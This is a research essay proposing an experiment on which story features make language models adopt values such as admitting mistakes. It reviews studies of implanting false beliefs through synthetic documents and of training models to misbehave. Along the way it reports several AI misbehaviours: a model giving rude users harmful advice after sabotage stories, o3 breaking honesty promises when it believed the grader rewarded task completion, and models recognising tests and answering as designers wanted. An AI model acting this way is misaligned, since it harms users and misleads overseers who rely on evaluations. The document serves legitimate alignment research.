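Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured this with 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords that named colors, places, jobs or foods. The texts ranged from plain true statements to randomly shuffled words. In one fanciful text about hurricanes, people associate joy with the color vermilion. The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, repeating it 20 to 40 times among ordinary training examples, and then had the model complete other sentences on the same theme. After training on the hurricane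 text, the model completed a sentence about the color of polluted water by saying it was often a muddy brown but could also be vermilion.

To measure the spread, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before training and averaged the result over the test sentences:

spread = average of *P*<sub>after</sub>(keyword | sentence) / *P*<sub>before</sub>(keyword | sentence)

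If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.01% to 1% in a sentence about sand, that sentence contributes a ratio of 100.

The keyword's improbability in its original text before training was the best predictor of spread, better than the text's length, reading difficulty or overall penalty. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand tended to spread, while more probable ones spread very little. The pattern appeared in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. The rarity of the words themselves does not explain it, because the pattern also held among the 110 different texts that shared each keyword.

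As few as three exposures to a text were enough to cause this spread, even when they were 20 training steps apart. The spread had limits, though, as "vermilion" appeared far more often in sentences about color than in sentences about countries or jobs.

The researchers also changed the amount of surprise directly. For the 48 texts that spread most, they added versions that made the keyword easier to predict by leading up to it through intermediate ideas. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, although the models still learned the original texts. This is good evidence that surprise causes the spread, but it doesn't show how. In PaLM 2, texts that the model memorized faster also spread faster, but memorization and spread were not closely linked in Gemma or Llama.

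Counterintuitive content can help people remember a story, but it affects models differently. The hurricane text gives no reason to think that polluted water is vermilion, so the word's spread to that context is a mistake. A story in which a ship's computer makes a very improbable confession might make the model more likely to confess in other situations, which a developer would welcome, or it might only make the model use an odd word whenever it writes about ships. Sun and colleagues tested single words, so their results don't show which would happen.

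Slocum and colleagues found that more surprising false facts, meaning those a model considered less probable beforehand, were harder to implant. Across their 24 facts, this prior probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success on most tests. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. By Sun's measure this is a hundredfold increase, but the model will still almost always give a different answer. Slocum and colleagues counted a fact as implanted only when the model favored it over the true alternative, which thousands of pages of ordinary text may support. A story about conduct that is implausible to a model might therefore cause many small changes in the model's probabilities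 and still need a lot of support before the model usually chose that conduct.

### Copies, paraphrases and new versions

Developers who want a model to learn from a story can repeat it word for word, reword it or present the same material in other forms. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared these methods using 36 computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were too recent for their models to have read. Language models paraphrased each document nine times and turned it into a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers.

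In the experiment closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed the original training of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and added the documents for 100 steps. Each version of the model received the same number of tokens from the documents, then answered multiple-choice questions on facts stated in them and conclusions readers could draw from them.

| Text added to training | Correct on stated facts | Correct on conclusions |
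|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Exact copies | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and new forms | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| New forms only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases were hardly better than copies, while the new forms helped with both kinds of question. The improvement on stated facts is surprising, because those questions came from sentences in the originals and the new forms contained the exact answers less often than the copies did. But when the model had to complete a sentence with the right words, training only on new forms gave those words about one seventh of the probability that exact copies did. Mixing new forms with originals and paraphrases gave the best results on that test.

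Earlier studies disagreed about paraphrasing, and Lee and colleagues trace the disagreement to batch size, the number of texts a model processes before each change to its parameters. With small batches, exact copies helped for about 20 exposures, after which the model's performance dropped sharply. Paraphrases delayed the drop, and the model kept improving for about 40 exposures. Large batches include more unrelated text alongside each document, which seems to prevent the drop even without paraphrasing, and paraphrases lose most of their advantage. The new forms kept their advantage in large batches, but they did little for a model with 1 billion parameters. Their benefit grew with model size up to 32 billion parameters.

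Slocum and colleagues found something similar with false beliefs. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts generated them. Greater variety made little difference when they asked about the false fact directly, but it helped a great deal when the model had to use the fact in a practical task or work out its consequences. Repeating a smaller set of documents many times also worked well for the more plausible facts. But for one absurd fact, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%, even with the same amount of training.

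Well-loved stories gain this variety without a developer's help, through reviews, study guides and imitations. If models learn values the way they learn facts, a novel that people discuss should have a large advantage over a fable they only quote, even when both have the same number of tokens. In a small test with two documents, Lee and colleagues found that explanations written by people on the web helped in much the same way as synthetic ones.

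But a model can know a story thoroughly and still not act on it. The closest evidence about behavior comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found that documents imitating varied web text, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, reduced misalignment more than the other types they tried. Those documents also differed in style and content, so we can't attribute the result to variety alone.

Variety also helps keep a model from learning unintended lessons. The Gemini team tried to teach its model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear. Each example looked reasonable, but nearly every one ended with a request for clarification, and the model began asking for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Similarly, if an AI confesses a mistake in every story, the model could learn to confess to mistakes it never made. Including stories in which the AI checks its work and finds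 nothing wrong could help the model learn when there is something to confess.

Some repeated features affect only a model's style. Google DeepMind found that more than a fifth of its training conversations opened by validating the user's feelings. When the team removed those conversations and retrained the model, the share of its replies that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The team had suspected that this habit made the model more likely to confirm a user's delusions, but removing the conversations did not clearly change how often it did so.

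## How to measure which story features shape a model

Psychologists have measured how well people remember and retell stories, and AI researchers have measured how stories affect models, but they used different stories. Searches found no published work that tests whether a story's human recall or retelling score predicts its influence on a model. The study proposed here would test this. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are suggestions.

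The study would deal with one value, admitting one's own mistake even when doing so has bad consequences for oneself. Models that carry out long jobs have many chances to act on this value, and it is fairly easy to check whether they did, for example whether an agent that overwrote a customer's file reported it.

### Sixteen versions of each story

Suppose a ship's navigator discovers an error in a course already set and will lose the job for reporting it. Researchers could vary four features of this story.

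| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | The navigator is the ship's computer. | The navigator is a person. |
| Outcome | The navigator reports the error, loses the job and later earns the captain's trust. | The navigator hides the error and loses the job when the ship runs aground. |
| Reasons | The narrator explains the navigator's choice. | The narrator describes the harbor at the same length. |
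| Event | A buoy in an unexpected place reveals the error. | A church bell ringing under the water reveals the error. |

Combining the features in every possible way gives 16 versions. Eight have an AI protagonist and eight have a human one, and the other three features are equally common in both groups, so every version helps to measure all four features. The design can also show whether one feature's effect depends on another, such as whether narrated reasons matter only when the protagonist is an AI.

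Other details have to stay the same. A model told from the start that a character went to MIT might also make the character rich and set the story in Boston, so *Story Imprinting* filled in the university names last. The protagonist could also be left blank until the last step, but then the story can't include anything that only one kind of navigator could do, such as drink coffee. The buoy and the bell both have to lead to the discovery, so that neither has more causal connections than the other.

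The outcome is the hardest feature to isolate, because varying it changes both what the navigator does and what happens afterwards. The experiment with two endings for the George Washington story had the same problem. A smaller side experiment could remove the endings and compare only the navigator's reporting with hiding.

One plot is not enough, because the bell might be memorable for reasons other than surprise. The researchers would need about 400 basic plots (6,400 stories in all), with pharmacists, accountants and translators as well as navigators.

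### Scoring the stories with people

People would score all 16 versions of each of 24 plots, 384 stories in total. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable recall test. Participants have five minutes to read a story, which then disappears, and they type as much of it as they can remember, in the original wording where possible. Here, though, coders would score only the meaning, as in the retelling experiments. The same participants would try to recall the story again a week later.

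Each story would also go through five retelling chains of three people each. If ten people recalled each story and every participant was given five stories from different plots, the recall test would need 768 people and the chains 1,152. Breithaupt's retelling experiments had several times as many participants, so recruiting this many is feasible. Participants should also say which of their five stories they would tell a friend, because the chains don't measure which stories people choose to pass on.

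### Training the models

Each model would learn from 4,000 stories. Either 100 or 400 of these would be about mistakes, and the rest would be everyday stories without mistakes. A model's mistake stories would all use the same version out of the 16. They would also contain a tracer. On discovering the error, the protagonist would start talking about moths in some training sets and about glaciers in others.

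The researchers would train four models on each version, one for each combination of tracer and number of stories, for 64 in total. They would train eight more on everyday stories alone, and another eight on essays about mistakes, in which no character makes a choice.

The tracer is especially useful when the navigator hides the error and suffers for it. A model that imitates this navigator should talk about moths and hide its own mistakes. If it learned the story's lesson instead, it should admit its mistakes, whether or not it mentions moths. Testing only whether the model admits mistakes would show whether it had become more honest, but not whether it had picked up the navigator's other habits.

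### Three separate tests

The researchers would test self-description, stated values and conduct separately, because models that give similar answers about their values can differ greatly in conduct. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that vague concepts and weak causal tests lead researchers to read too much into models' behavior. To avoid this, the researchers should decide what counts as an admission before they train any models.

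To measure self-description, researchers would ask each model what it is and what it usually does after making a mistake. To measure stated values, they would ask it to choose between honesty and other goods, such as finishing on time. Hao and Ho have a good procedure for such choices. They collected 64 answers for most scenarios, varied the order of the options, and checked their judging model against human labels.

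Conduct is harder to test, because the model has to make a mistake first. Researchers could give it a transcript in which it has already deleted the wrong file, but it might treat that as somebody else's mistake. They would do better to give it tasks hard enough to produce real errors, and to end each task with a check that shows the model its error before it writes its report.

The consequences of admitting the mistake should vary too. In one job, an admission might mean an extra hour of work, and in another, the user might give the rest of the project to a different model. In Baines and colleagues' trading game, when no later example had contradicted the charter, models kept following it even as the crew it favored became more expensive. After training in which 2% of the examples broke the charter, they followed it less and less as the price rose. A test with only one consequence could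 miss such a difference.

Some jobs should contain no mistake at all, to catch a model that simply confesses to everything.

### The regression

The researchers could estimate all four effects at once with a regression:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>AI + *b*<sub>2</sub>reported + *b*<sub>3</sub>reasons + *b*<sub>4</sub>surprise + *c* ln *n* + *d* tracer + *u*<sub>run</sub>

Here *p* is the probability that the model mentions its tracer after discovering a mistake. The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Each feature is 1 if the stories have it and 0 if they don't, so *b*<sub>4</sub> is the change in log-odds due to the surprising event. *n* is the number of stories with the tracer, and *d* accounts for the possibility that the model picks up some tracers, such as moths, more easily than others, such as glaciers. *u*<sub>run</sub> has a separate value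 for each training run and accounts for chance effects on all of that model's answers. A second regression would replace *p* with the probability that the model admits its mistake.

The university experiment illustrates the size of *b*. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' tracer in 49.6% of chats and the other characters' tracer in 21.7%. The odds are 0.496/0.504 = 0.98 and 0.217/0.783 = 0.28, so the odds ratio is about 3.6. Its logarithm gives *b* = 1.27. The same effect would raise a rate of 10% to about 28%.

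We can also roughly estimate *c*. In the sabotage experiment, Kimi-K2.6 gave rude users harmful advice in 18.6% of chats after 100 sabotage stories and in 59.9% after 2,000. The log-odds rose by 1.88 while ln *n* rose by 3.00, so *c* is about 0.63, and each doubling of the number of stories multiplied the odds by about 1.5. With only two points, we can't tell whether the log-odds rise linearly with ln *n*. Models without any mistake stories need a separate comparison because ln 0 is undefined.

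*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why log-odds are better than percentage points for such comparisons. A model that already does something 95% of the time can't do it 20 points more often, so a strong influence may look weak in percentage points. Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, so the paper adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. A model that never admits a mistake in 300 jobs would then get a rate of 1/302.

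### How much survives later training

After the first tests, the researchers would make two copies of every model and train them further. One copy would learn from unrelated coding tasks. The other would learn from ordinary chats, 2% of which show an assistant glossing over an error. Persistence is then

persistence = effect after later training / effect before it

A value of 1 means that later training left the effect unchanged, and 0 means that it removed the effect. The worked example below uses the misalignment rates that Tice and colleagues measured before and after post-training. Its effects are differences in log-odds between the models trained on documents about good AIs and the baseline.

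| When the model got the documents | Effect before | Effect after | Persistence in log-odds | Persistence in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | −2.11 | −1.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Midtraining only | −2.55 | −1.02 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| After midtraining | −4.39 | −1.45 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

On both scales, the effect lasted best when the model got the documents throughout. But the order of the other two conditions depends on the scale, so the researchers should choose a scale before they see the results. Very low rates also need precise measurement, because the difference between 1% and 2% is large in log-odds.

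The persistence ratio makes no sense when the first effect is small. Including documents about bad AIs throughout training raised the log-odds of misalignment by 0.24, but after post-training that model was 0.63 below the baseline, which would give a ratio of −2.6. The researchers should report persistence only when the first effect is clearly different from zero.

### Why 1,000 answers can count as one

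Collecting 1,000 answers from one trained model doesn't give 1,000 independent tests of the stories. If the random order of the training examples happened to make that model unusually frank, all of its answers will reflect this.

Chance differences between training runs can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the error researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.

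Suppose a model mentions its tracer in 30% of chats, and the log-odds of a mention vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. A thousand chats with one model give that model's log-odds with a standard error of 0.07. But if we use that result to estimate what the stories do in general, the standard error is √(0.3² + 0.07²), or 0.31. Ten thousand chats would lower it only to 0.30.

The next table shows the smallest effect that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

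| Models in each group | Smallest detectable odds ratio | A rate of 30% would have to rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 59% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 32 | 1.2 | 35% |

A study with one model in each group could reliably detect only effects about as large as the elite universities effect. A study with four models for each of two versions would still miss most moderate effects. The proposed design detects moderate effects much more reliably because each feature divides the 64 models into two groups of 32.

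### Comparing people and models

Comparing people with models by rank correlation has very little power with six or fewer features. The test ranks the features by how much they help human retelling, ranks them again by how much they help a model adopt something, and correlates the two rankings. With six features, the correlation is 1 − *D*/35, where *D* is the sum of the squared differences in rank, and it has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. *D* can therefore be at most 4, so the two rankings could differ only by swapping one or two separate pairs of neighbors. With the four features in this study, even perfect agreement would not be significant, because four features have 24 possible orders and chance alone would produce perfect agreement or its exact reverse 8% of the time.

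If we compare the 16 versions instead, the required correlation drops to about 0.5. But the versions aren't 16 independent pieces of evidence, because they are combinations of the same four features.

It would be better to test the human scores directly. For each of the 24 plots, the researchers could take the four versions that people retold best and the four they retold worst, giving two sets of 96 stories with the same plots. They would then train 16 new models on both sets together. For eight models, the well-retold stories would mention moths and the poorly retold ones glaciers. For the other eight, these tracers would be swapped. If the same features matter for people and models, the models should adopt the tracer from the well-retold stories more often. The two sets should contain equal numbers of navigators who report their errors and who hide them, because a model might avoid imitating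 those who hide them.

### Other explanations to rule out

Narrated reasons make a story longer, which gives a model more text to learn from. The version without reasons therefore replaces them with an equally long description of the harbor. The tracer should also appear at about the same point in every version.

Any text about mistakes could make a model more alert to its own, whatever the characters do. Højmark and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by training two copies of a model on opposite claims. In one set of documents, the automated grader that scores the model's work rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. They used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in its reward-based training, before any safety training. Both sets of documents made an early version break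 a promise to be honest less often than it had before training on them, probably because both made honesty more prominent. But comparing the two copies still showed the effect of the claims about the grader. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

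Every version of the navigator's story is about a mistake, so comparing versions should largely cancel the effect of the topic. To find out whether the stories have any effect beyond that of their topic, the researchers would compare the models trained on them with the eight trained only on essays.

The o3 results also suggest that a model may be honest because it expects honesty to be rewarded. Some models in Højmark and colleagues' experiments recognized the test and said that they were choosing the answer its designers wanted. The researchers should therefore place the mistakes in ordinary-looking jobs and record how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. Counting these mentions won't catch a model that recognizes the test without writing it down. If one version of the story makes models mention tests more often, then admitting mistakes more often after that version is weak evidence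 of honesty.

Training on neutral stories can also change a model's choices, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, so the right comparison is with the eight models trained on everyday stories, not with the original model.

Training can also damage a model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave or to play a character. Of 18,584 texts from several models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI or laboratory in those documents. In a sample of 300 of these texts, 41% of the mentions had nothing to do with the prompt. Commenters disputed how much damage the tests revealed, and one pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow instructions less exactly. A model that mentions moths in a conversation about taxes hasn't shown that it learned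 how the navigator reacts to a mistake. The researchers should therefore count tracers in chats without mistakes and subtract that rate from the rate in chats with mistakes.

The tests of conduct also need checking. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one known authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and confirmed that their method identified the right one. Researchers studying stories could do something similar by training one model directly to admit its mistakes and another to hide them. If a test doesn't distinguish these two models, it won't detect the smaller effect of a story.

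### Fine-tuning, midtraining or tracing

The proposed study uses fine-tuning because it takes little enough compute to repeat. In *Story Imprinting*, 8,000 stories came to about 5.5 million tokens, so 4,000 would be about 2.8 million, and the first 80 models would need about 220 million in total. But stories then make up an unrealistically large share of the final training. Results can also depend on the training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) reports that what researchers find inside a model trained to misbehave depends strongly on how they trained it.

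Pretraining is more realistic but takes far more computation. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, and they didn't have the computing resources to repeat any. Eighty such runs would take 1.6 million hours, or about 180 years on a single processor.

Training at a later stage takes much less compute. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, Tice's midtraining took about 1,800 hours per run, and the extra billion-token stage after it took about 36. A small model would need even less, but it might not show the effect. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues tried, with 4 billion parameters, behaved the same regardless of how much midtraining it got.

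Baines and colleagues also used a shortcut that avoids repeating post-training for every model. They midtrained a base model, calculated how much each parameter had changed, and added those changes to an existing chat version. This method can't show whether an effect would survive post-training, because the chat model had already been post-trained when the changes were added.

Data attribution, which traces a model's behavior back to its training documents, could be used to study real stories at the frequency they occur in training data. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns that removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing a whole mixture of documents are different changes. An estimate for one doesn't tell us the effect of the others. A story that helped form a habit early in training may also have no further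 effect if the model is trained on it again later.

The size of the text unit being scored also matters. Matlin and colleagues describe work by Coalson et al. (2025) on the sources of a small model's toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Finding small clusters of influential words and discouraging the model from learning them reduced it by a factor of 4 to 10. A novel's influence on a model might likewise come from a few sentences, which a score for the whole book would not identify.

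Some errors come from the estimates themselves. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow a model's training step by step, and offers a version adapted to AdamW, a common training algorithm, to correct the largest error. The best check is still to retrain the model without the highly ranked examples, as *Concept Influence* (2026) does for traits such as sycophancy.

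Training on relevant documents may not be enough to produce the behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web pages for text that activated the parts of a model associated with misaligned characters, and found many stories about villains and domination. After training on such pages, tidied up and paired with matching questions, models gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with the highest rate was incoherent in 32% of its answers. The researchers then had another model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. Training on these raised the highest misalignment rate to 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. The same procedure with random pages produced a misalignment rate of only 4.0% in the same model.

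Both the content of the pages and their form or wording therefore mattered. This is a problem for the proposed study because a language model would write its stories. People should also write some of the stories, in all 16 versions, so that the researchers can check whether the same features matter in those.

| Method | Cost | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2.8 million tokens per model | Comparing features in many models | Stories make up too much of the final training |
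| Extra stage after midtraining | About 36 H100 hours per run in Tice's models | Checking the strongest effects in more realistic training | Each model still needs post-training |
| Full pretraining | About 20,000 H100 hours per run | Studying effects over the whole of training | Too expensive to repeat |
| Data attribution | No retraining for the first estimates | Finding real stories worth testing | Can't isolate one feature of a story |

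The best order would be to fine-tune all the models first, then test only the strongest and weakest features in later-stage training, with several runs of each. Attribution could show whether real stories with the strongest feature also rank highly, but only retraining could confirm that those stories affect the model.

### Which results would count

A feature should count as shared only if it improves human recall or retelling and also makes models adopt more from the stories. The effect should recur in another model and with another value, such as keeping a promise. The evidence would be even stronger if models also adopted more from stories that people retell well than from those they retell badly.

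A feature that clearly helps people but not models would be evidence against a shared set of features. The bell under the water might be one, if it helped people remember the story but only made models mention bells more often. Narrated reasons might help models but not people, because models could learn from them while people left them out of their retellings.

A statistically insignificant result would not by itself show that a feature has no effect on models. The researchers should decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, for example odds ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. Under the assumptions used above, 32 models in each group would give a 95% confidence interval extending about 16% on either side of the estimated odds ratio. If the estimate were close to 1, the whole interval would lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

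Measurements of tracers and conduct may also give different results. If an AI protagonist made models talk about moths more often but didn't change how often they admitted mistakes, the models would have picked up the character's habits but not the value. People and models would then share the feature's effect only on the spread of habits, and a developer who wanted honest models would have little reason to use it.
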